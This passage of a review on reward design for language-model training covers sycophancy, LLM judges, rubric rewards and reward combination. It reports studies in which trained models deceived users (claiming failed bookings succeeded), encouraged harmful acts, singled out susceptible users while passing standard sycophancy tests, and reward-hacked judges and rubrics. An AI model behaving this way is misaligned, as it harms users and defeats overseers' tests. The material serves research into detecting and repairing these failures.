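The evidence is most mixed on whether a biased reward makes the policy more sycophantic. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and during it the model became more likely to praise texts that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers less often repeated users' mistakes or shifted towards the user's guess.

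*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tracks sycophancy in three small open models through every stage of training, using three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, the Perez test measures agreement with users' opinions, and ELEPHANT measures flattery and excessive tact in personal advice. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

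| Test | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning on sample answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
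| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Fine-tuning on sample answers had a much larger effect on the advice test. One of the biggest late increases, from 81.8% to 93.5% for OLMo 3, came from reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, which involved no human approval.

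These results weaken the claim that preference data is the main source of sycophancy, but they don't rule out that rewarding approval contributes to it. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the sample answers, which could have introduced a tendency to agree. In all three model families, the preferred answers also activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy more than the rejected answers did. Finally, the preference stage used fixed pairs of answers, which give a policy less opportunity to exploit a rater than repeated training on fresh reactions does.

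An experiment that varied only the reward provides stronger evidence of amplification. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a three-billion-weight Llama model against an LLM judge instructed to either emphasise or suppress a value such as supportiveness. After 10 training steps, copies trained with the value emphasised wrongly agreed with users 0.34 percentage points more often than copies trained with it suppressed. After 1,000 steps the gap was 2.95 points, and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. The researchers had picked values likely to favour sycophancy, and randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that training can amplify a bias towards sycophancy, but not how common that bias is.

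### Training against simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how extreme a model's behaviour becomes when it is rewarded for user approval. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, a second model generated their ratings, and an algorithm that learns from single answers labelled good or bad updated the first model. Training stopped when the users' satisfaction stopped rising.

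The team built four settings in which some bad answers would please the user. The starting model had been trained for safety and mostly behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- **Therapy.** The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.
- **Booking.** When the booking tool failed, the model claimed that the ticket was booked, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
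- **Advice.** The model left out the risks of a harmful act, such as starting to smoke, that a user was considering.
- **Politics.** The model agreed strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart using descriptions of the users' character, and the result held even when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible.

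A small minority of susceptible users is enough to reward a model for giving them bad advice. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and reward only encouragement, while the other 98% reward only caution. A model that gives everyone the same advice gets an average reward of 0.98 per conversation if it is cautious and 0.02 if it is encouraging. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets 1.00 by giving each the advice it rewards. The 98% never see the bad advice, so they can't rate it down, and the change appears as a two-point improvement in average approval.

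The study's main weakness is its simulated users. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that led these users to reward bad answers, and they concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. Their results show what training does if such users exist and the model can recognise them, but not how common such users are. The behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights, so it was not limited to one small model.

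### What agreeable advice does to people

A sycophantic answer might be harmless if people discounted it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested how often models approve of what users have done and what effect that approval has.

In the first part, the researchers gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They measured how often the models endorsed the user's action, counting only responses that explicitly took a side. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, models endorsed the action 48% more often than people did, which probably means 48 percentage points, because the chart shows differences from a human rate of 39%. The prompts also included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that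 these posters had, but models endorsed the poster's action 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the rate was 47%.

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an example in which someone asked whether it was wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply was that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered "No", called the intention to clean up commendable, and blamed the park.

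The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers chose posts with a guilty verdict, although they got similar results with other human baselines. Many model responses took no explicit side. For the harmful acts, the median model took an explicit side in only 1,432 of 6,560 cases. If it endorsed 47% of those, it endorsed about one in ten of all the statements.

The second part consisted of three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which people online had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

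| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

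Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of the letters written after disapproving advice, 75% contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of those written after approving advice. Participants' judgement of themselves did not differ significantly according to whether they were told the reply came from an AI, or whether its tone was warm or neutral.

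The experiments are good evidence that people give higher ratings to advice that approves of them, even when it makes them less willing to repair a relationship. They don't show how much of the effect comes from flattery and how much from disapproval, because there was no neutral reply. The researchers found that people read "neutral" replies as approval. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right, and the researchers did not check what people did afterwards. Agreement may also matter less for other decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that chatbots made deliberately more sycophantic than usual did not push participants' choices towards extremes.

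### How sycophantic current models are

Published sycophancy rates for 2026 range from nearly zero to 100%, mostly because studies count different things. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only cases where a model agreed with a claim it should have corrected or qualified. Across 3,298 test messages, rates for 14 models ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. The average rate was highest, at 34.2%, for users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, and was 14.0% for the most open users.

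Adding a short profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate for every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. This source of sycophancy operates after training, so a developer who tests a model without its memory features will miss it.

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often 17 models reversed their stance. Gemini-3-Flash did so in 5.3% of cases and Mistral-7B in 55.7%. All eight closed models did so in at most 17.5% of cases, while most of the open models had higher rates. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that every model offered more considerations for the user's position than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. These results are compatible, because a model can favour the user's position in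 this way and still correct a clear mistake.

Small choices in a test can also change the score. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user's message is phrased as a question instead of an assertion, and that researchers often rely on an automated judge without checking its scores against human judgments. In an audit of Gemini models, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that more sycophantic answers also tended to be less truthful, with a correlation of 0.40. But one judge gave both scores together, so its errors may account for part of the correlation. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models than those in these comparisons.

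### The case for using approval anyway

Approval does carry information. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Raters in the 2023 experiments mostly preferred true answers when they were explained well, and much of the agreement they rewarded in other data was deserved. A developer who discarded all approval data would lose reports of misunderstood requests, broken code and unwanted lectures. But users can also give a thumbs-down to a correction they needed, so approval is most useful when they can check the answer, for example by running the code.

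Another defence is that users are entitled to the assistant they prefer. OpenAI argued that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, and planned to let people choose between several. That is a good argument for letting users choose the tone. In the *Science* experiments, a warm tone did not change people's judgement of themselves, so a user can have a friendly assistant without being misled.

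The argument is weaker for the substance of advice. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many of those who preferred it had misjudged what they were getting. Someone who asks whether they were wrong and receives flattery hasn't chosen it in the way that someone who asks for encouragement has. When the question is about a quarrel, some of the harm also falls on the other person, who doesn't get to rate the answer.

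### Repairing the signal

If the fault lies in rating too early, developers can ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences of an answer before the rater judges it, a method they call hindsight simulation. They contrast two ways to value a conversation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b^H(\cdot\mid z^H)}\big[U(s,z^H)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W(\cdot\mid z^W)}\big[U(s,z^H)\big]$$

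In both, s is the state of the world and z<sup>H</sup> is the user's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what they do next. U is the benefit they can expect from acting in that world. Foresight draws s from the user's beliefs b<sup>H</sup>, which the chatbot can distort. Hindsight draws s from a separate model's prediction P<sup>W</sup>, based on information z<sup>W</sup> that excludes the conversation.

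Suppose a user wants an 8K television and the shop has none. Buying a suitable set at the best price is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that a set is 8K and the user is 90% sure that this is true, the foresight value of the purchase is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The honest answer leads to no purchase and is worth 0, so an immediate rating favours the lie. If the separate model has the set's true resolution, the lie is worth −1 in hindsight, which is less than the honest answer. An imperfect estimate can also favour honesty. If the separate model gave the set a 30% chance of being 8K, the lie would be worth −0.4. The chatbot can't cause errors in the separate model's estimate, but a large enough error would still reward the lie. At 60%, for example, the lie would be worth 0.2.

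Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop, where a 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer and predicted the outcomes. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose steadily while real benefit to the customers fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings also did better on general tests of truthfulness, and the researchers report gains in benefit and satisfaction in a study with people.

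A shop is an easy case because a table lists what each product does, but no such table exists for whether a friend will accept an apology. Waiting for real outcomes helps only if the developer measures the right ones. OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but participants in the *Science* experiments said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that flattered them. A reward for return visits could therefore still encourage flattery, over a longer period.

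Better raters should help where the problem is that raters lack knowledge. To estimate the most that perfect judgement could achieve, Sharma and colleagues had an ideal rater, which always preferred the truth, choose among 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 25% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 75% when the Claude 2 preference model chose. Expert raters can't select a truthful answer that the model never produces. The Claude 2 preference model also chose more truthful answers after a much simpler change, which was to put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation.

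Adding safety data and filtering out harmful conversations are less dependable. When Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into training, harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when that data made up 75% of the total. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which the filter was worse at catching.

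Separate sycophancy tests would have given OpenAI's reviewers firmer evidence than their feeling that the model was off. But the models that had learned to manipulate users often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than before training, and when the model targeted only 2% of users, the scores showed no difference at all. The tests used ordinary prompts without the cues that triggered the behaviour. Developers therefore need to test with conversations like those in training, and to compare the advice given to different kinds of user with the same problem. The tests should also include users who are right, because otherwise a model that disputes everything would get a perfect score.

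## Having a model grade quality and style

No formula computes whether an answer is complete, tactful or funny, and users reward flattery as well as quality when they rate answers. A developer can instead write a grading prompt that describes the quality they want and have a language model, called an LLM judge, use it to score every rollout. This works for almost any quality a developer can describe, but the policy learns what the judge rewards, which may differ from what the developer wrote.

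### Grades, comparisons, rubrics and checklists

The simplest judge reads the prompt and answer, then gives one overall grade, for example from 1 to 10. This takes one model call per answer, but the grades tend to bunch together. *From General to Targeted Rewards* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a judge of this kind on long answers from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the mean grade was 99%. When grades are that close, small random differences in grading determine which answers training reinforces.

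A pairwise judge compares two answers and picks the better one. As with human comparisons, the winner may still be bad. Developers can train directly on the chosen and rejected answers, or set each rollout's reward to the share of comparisons it wins. Sixteen rollouts make 120 pairs, so judging every pair in both orders takes 240 calls, compared with 16 for grading each rollout separately.

A rubric splits quality into criteria with weights. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe, the judge decides whether answer ŷ to prompt x meets each of k criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

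$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j}$$

Here w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of criterion j, and c<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A developer can use the same rubric for every prompt or write one for each. A checklist is a set of yes/no questions written for a single prompt, such as "Is the text in Spanish?" It should cover everything an acceptable answer needs, and its reward is the same weighted average.

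Suppose a user asks for a short, polite email telling a landlord that the boiler has been broken since Monday and requesting a repair. The table shows scores for two emails, using Gunjal and colleagues' weights: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

| Criterion | Weight | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the boiler has been broken since Monday | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
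| Asks for a repair | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps a polite tone | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests times for a visit | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids inventing facts | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Score | 3.9 in total | 3.6/3.9 = 0.92 | 3.0/3.9 = 0.77 |

Email B includes a made-up sick child to add urgency. If the judge misses the invention, B scores 1.00 and beats A. A better judge would catch it, but no judge that applied the rubric faithfully would penalise B if it ran to 600 words, because the rubric has no item for "short".

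### What rubrics and checklists add to a plain grade

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on another 1,000 prompts. In the rubric runs shown here, the judge read the rubric and gave a single grade from 1 to 10. This generally worked better than adding up the rubric items.

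| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain grade | 23.9% |
| Grade by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Grade with a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Grade with a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Grade with a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

The best rubric gained 12 points over the plain grade, but a reference answer or a rubric alone gave roughly two-thirds of that gain. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving the judge some information about the right answer, in whatever form. In other runs, a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

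GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also graded the policies on HealthBench, so some of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. GPQA-Diamond provides better evidence because it is a multiple-choice science test with known answers. The relative gain there was up to 7% over using a plain grade as the reward.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) covers everyday requests, starting from 130,000 WildChat prompts. Small models answered each prompt with varying success, and a larger model listed the ways an answer could fail and weighted each one from 0 to 100. The larger model then graded two answers on every checklist item, and the team averaged 25 sampled grades for each. Where code could check an item exactly, the team averaged in the program's result. The higher-scoring answer became the preferred one in direct preference optimisation.

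The table compares this with two other ways of choosing the preferred answer. The plain judge was the same model with almost the same prompt but no checklist. Skywork is a reward model with 27 billion weights. All three methods were used to train the same Qwen2.5-7B chat model.

| Source of preferences | IFEval (format rules) | InFoBench (detailed requests) | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval win rate |
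|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Plain judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The plain judge made the model worse on all five tests, and its grades for Spanish translations of a greeting suggest why. It gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

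The title is too strong, though. Checklists did best on tests of whether an answer does everything the user asked, but Skywork did clearly better on AlpacaEval, which measures general preference. Checklists also take a lot of computing time. Grading all the prompts took about four days on eight H100 processors. Sampling five grades instead of 25 cut the time by 55%, but made results less consistent on the hardest constraints.

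Rubrics can help even where a program can check the final result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious reasoning steps, which a check of the final result would miss.

### Grading an answer by what a reader can learn from it

Guo and colleagues replace the judge's opinion of a long answer with a reading test. They call the method ProxyReward. GPT-4o-mini wrote 9,271 questions that need long answers and, for each one, about 15 true-or-false questions on facts that a good answer should contain. The policy sees only the main question. GPT-4o-mini then reads the policy's answer y and tries to answer the l smaller questions from it. The reward is the share it gets right:

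$$S(y)=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l}\mathbf{1}[a'_j=\hat a_j]$$

Here a′<sub>j</sub> is the reader's answer to question j and â<sub>j</sub> is the stored one. Suppose the policy explains how the Suez Canal changed trade, and the reader gets 9 of 15 questions right, for a reward of 0.60. If the policy adds a paragraph that lets the reader answer three more correctly, the reward rises to 0.80.

The method measures whether an answer contains specific information, stated clearly enough for a reader to find. An answer that sounds thorough but gives few facts scores badly. Tone, order, length and false claims about other matters don't affect the score unless the questions cover them. The paragraph on the canal could therefore raise the score even if it were dull, in the wrong place and half wrong. A model also wrote the stored answers, so any mistakes in them become part of the reward.

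Most of the stored answers are "True", which favours a credulous reader. The reader evidently didn't answer "True" every time, because the untrained Qwen models' answers averaged only 38% to 51%. But a policy could still assert as many plausible facts as possible, since few questions have "False" as the right answer.

After two rounds of training, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 32.4% to 35.1% on ProxyQA, a test of the same kind with human-written questions, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 25.0% to 30.1%. Training on a plain judge's grades instead lowered their scores to 25.7% and 23.4%. The paper's headline gain of 20% is relative and comes from the models that improved most. Since ProxyQA measures nearly the same thing as the reward, the results show that the answers cover facts better, but not whether people would prefer them.

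### The goblins in ChatGPT

Personality is harder to break into facts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented failure of a style reward. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the instructions for one, "Nerdy", called for a playful, wise mentor with a passion for science. OpenAI trained its models to adopt this style with a dedicated reward. The company has not said whether a prompted judge or a trained reward model produced the score.

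After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in harmless metaphors. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere.

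To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. Comparing within a task matters because a request for a fantasy story is more likely to produce goblins and may also earn a high style score for other reasons. If 4 of 16 answers to one prompt mention goblins and average 0.72, while the other 12 average 0.66, the uplift for that prompt is the difference, 0.06. Under the Nerdy reward, the uplift for the creature words was positive in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If the words had made no difference, we would expect a positive uplift in about half of them.

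OpenAI didn't publish the size of the uplift, but even a small one can matter. With a KL penalty weight of 0.02, an uplift of 0.06 would eventually make a goblin answer 20 times as likely, relative to an equally good answer without one. The audit can't fully separate the effect of the word from that of the surrounding style, because answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the answer would test the effect of the word alone.

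The reward applied only to conversations with the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI concluded that the tic had transferred, and described a loop that could strengthen it. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain the tic, so the tic becomes more common in rollouts. Developers then reuse rollouts as sample answers for fine-tuning, and the next model starts out with the tic. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. By then a KL penalty helps little, because the reference model has usually learned the tic too.

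OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to the model's prompt in Codex. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model's weights. Word filters can also remove legitimate text, as most uses of "frog" in the data turned out to be, and they can't catch tics of rhythm or sentence structure.

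Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) produced a similar failure on purpose in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model with an ordinary judge and added 0.5 points whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. On instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit a bonus for certain words at about step 116, a bonus for a rigid format at about step 301, and a bonus for praising its own answer at about step 478.

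Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature spreads sooner if it already accompanies good answers. Early in training, the odds of finding the favoured words were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in failures, while the odds of finding self-praise were 0.53 times as high. Goblin metaphors would fit this pattern, since they are one way of being playful. The word bonus lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 33.3% to 27.3%. But the win rate on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, rose from 8.5% to 9.5%, so a developer who watched only that test would have missed the drop in instruction following.

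### Where judges go wrong

A judge can favour a feature even when nobody has added a bonus for it. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 for this, using pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In one set, the two answers had the same content, but one used headings and lists and the other used plain prose. In another, one answer was a padded version of the other. Each score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

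| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting might make an answer easier to read, so two people also compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, whereas the four judges other than GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A policy trained against one of those four judges would probably learn to put headings and lists in answers that don't need them.

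Soumik found almost no preference for whichever answer came first, with scores of at most 0.04. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found a preference for the first answer on every criterion and in every language. When the order of the answers was swapped, judges of overall quality chose the first position both times in 16.4% of comparisons and the second both times in 5.4%. The results may differ because Soumik used two identical answers, which are easy to recognise as a tie, while *PRIMEAPE* used different ones. The *PRIMEAPE* judges also favoured longer answers, picking them 68.7% of the time when people saw a tie and the judge didn't.

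Judges also tend to overrate their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found this in every judge it tested on medical questions, but the size of the effect depended on the measure. One GPT judge ranked its own answer above 93.7% of the competing answers, yet gave it fewer points than other judges did, apparently because it marked everything strictly. A policy is rarely its own judge, but judges can also favour models from their own family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models, while Llama judges showed no strong preference for other Llama models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave similarly to them, even models from other families. A policy could therefore gain points by sounding more like its judge.

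LLM judges can also reward a response for sounding authoritative. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a finding that invented references sway both LLM judges and people. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, rewarding self-praise did the most harm, lowering the HealthBench score from 47.4% to 36.1%.

Judges can even give credit for content that isn't there. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. With the weak judge, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed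 between 15% and 28%.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In 36.0% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 34.6%, the judge filled in a claim or explanation that the answer never gave. In the rest, the answer was on the right subject or made a related point but didn't make the required one. A vague answer that touches on many topics can therefore score well.

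### Meeting the rubric with a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three checking models compare the original model with the policy trained in medicine under the stronger judge. The checking models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

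The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that the answer avoided something. Writing more is the easiest way to satisfy such a rubric, and the trained policy's answers became longer and contained more false claims. The judges working without the rubric were also models, but their usual bias towards length can't explain their verdict, because they chose the shorter answers. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

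Rubrics can also contain plain mistakes. One chemistry question in Gunjal and colleagues' collection asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The model that wrote the rubric copied the word and gave a weight of 4 to explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility. An answer that pointed out the error could lose marks for doing so.

### Repairing the judge and the rubric

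The cheapest fix is a better grading procedure. Soumik had each judge score five criteria and reason step by step before choosing, then repeated the comparison with the answers swapped and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. Agreement with human choices rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 71.0%. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance. The procedure doubles the number of calls, and it has no obvious way to remove a preference for formatting, since swapping the answers doesn't change how they are formatted.

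Panels of several judges have a similar limit. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that panels and order swaps reduce disagreement between judges but don't correct a bias that they share. In its example, judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with the raw length of a response, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Choosing judges from different model families should at least reduce favouritism towards one family.

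A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments it roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine. But it can't make up for missing criteria, which developers can add themselves. The checklist researchers noticed that their policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without excess material, and in a suitable tone. Criteria against specific errors are harder to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their model-written rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%, perhaps because a model is bad at guessing which errors the policy will make. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and repair rubric defects before training starts.

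Another option is to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to look well organised, then earns a reward only some of the time. Duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria describe the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time, so the researchers also tried removing similar criteria together.

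GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3-8B's responses during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, served as the gold judge. The table shows the gold judge's scores on separate tests.

| Training | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average late in training | Science, best score | Science, average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
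| About 50% of criteria removed | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and hardly changed the best score. In science, the ordinary run's peak score was ten points higher than the dropout run's score late in training. A developer with access to a gold judge would therefore gain more by stopping at the peak than by adding dropout and training to the end. The training judge's score couldn't be used to decide when to stop, because in medicine it kept rising to 72% while the gold score fell.

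## Combining several signals into one reward

Every signal described so far fails when a policy optimises it alone, so developers usually combine several. The optimiser still needs one number for each rollout, and the formula that produces it determines how much of one quality the policy can give up to gain more of another.

### Scales and requirements

Signals have different scales. A reward model's scores might run from −5 to 5, novelty from 0 to 1, and token count from 50 to 3,000. When signals are added together, each one's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its spread among the rollouts. If the quality scores for a prompt typically differ by 2 points and the novelty scores by 0.05, equal weights give quality 40 times the influence of novelty. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, warns that a high-variance signal can dominate even when the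 developer has given the others substantial weights.

The developer can rescale a bounded signal to between 0 and 1 by fixing a worst and a best value. A Bradley–Terry score r has no natural zero, but σ(r − r<sub>ref</sub>), the probability that the answer beats a fixed reference answer, lies between 0 and 1.

The developer then has to separate requirements from preferences. A signal measures a requirement if high scores on other signals can't make up for failing it, such as whether code runs. It measures a preference if the developer would accept a slightly lower score in exchange for improvement elsewhere, such as how original a slogan is.

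### Five ways to combine the scores

Suppose a user asks for a slogan for a bicycle shop. Answer A is apt but familiar, with quality q = 0.8, novelty n = 0.3 and cost c = 0.4. Answer B is strange and short, with q = 0.4, n = 0.9 and c = 0.2.

| Form | Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.5q + 0.4n − 0.1c | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Product | q × n × (1 − c) | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Gate | The weighted sum if q is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
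| Cap | 0.5q + 0.4 × min(n, 0.5) − 0.1c | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Constraint | Highest average n with average q at least 0.6 and average c at most 0.5 | Half of all answers | Half of all answers |

In the weighted sum, novelty makes up for lost quality at a fixed rate. An extra 0.1 of novelty offsets a loss of 0.08 in quality, however poor the answer already is. Changing the weights for quality and novelty to 0.6 and 0.3 reverses the ranking, with A scoring 0.53 and B scoring 0.49.

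When scores are multiplied, their proportional changes matter, so halving the quality still raises the reward if the novelty more than doubles. A score near zero lowers the product severely, but B still wins here because none of its scores is that low. Kim and Seo got slightly better results from multiplying their text features than from adding them. However, DARLING's product of quality and diversity could rank the worst of four answers first.

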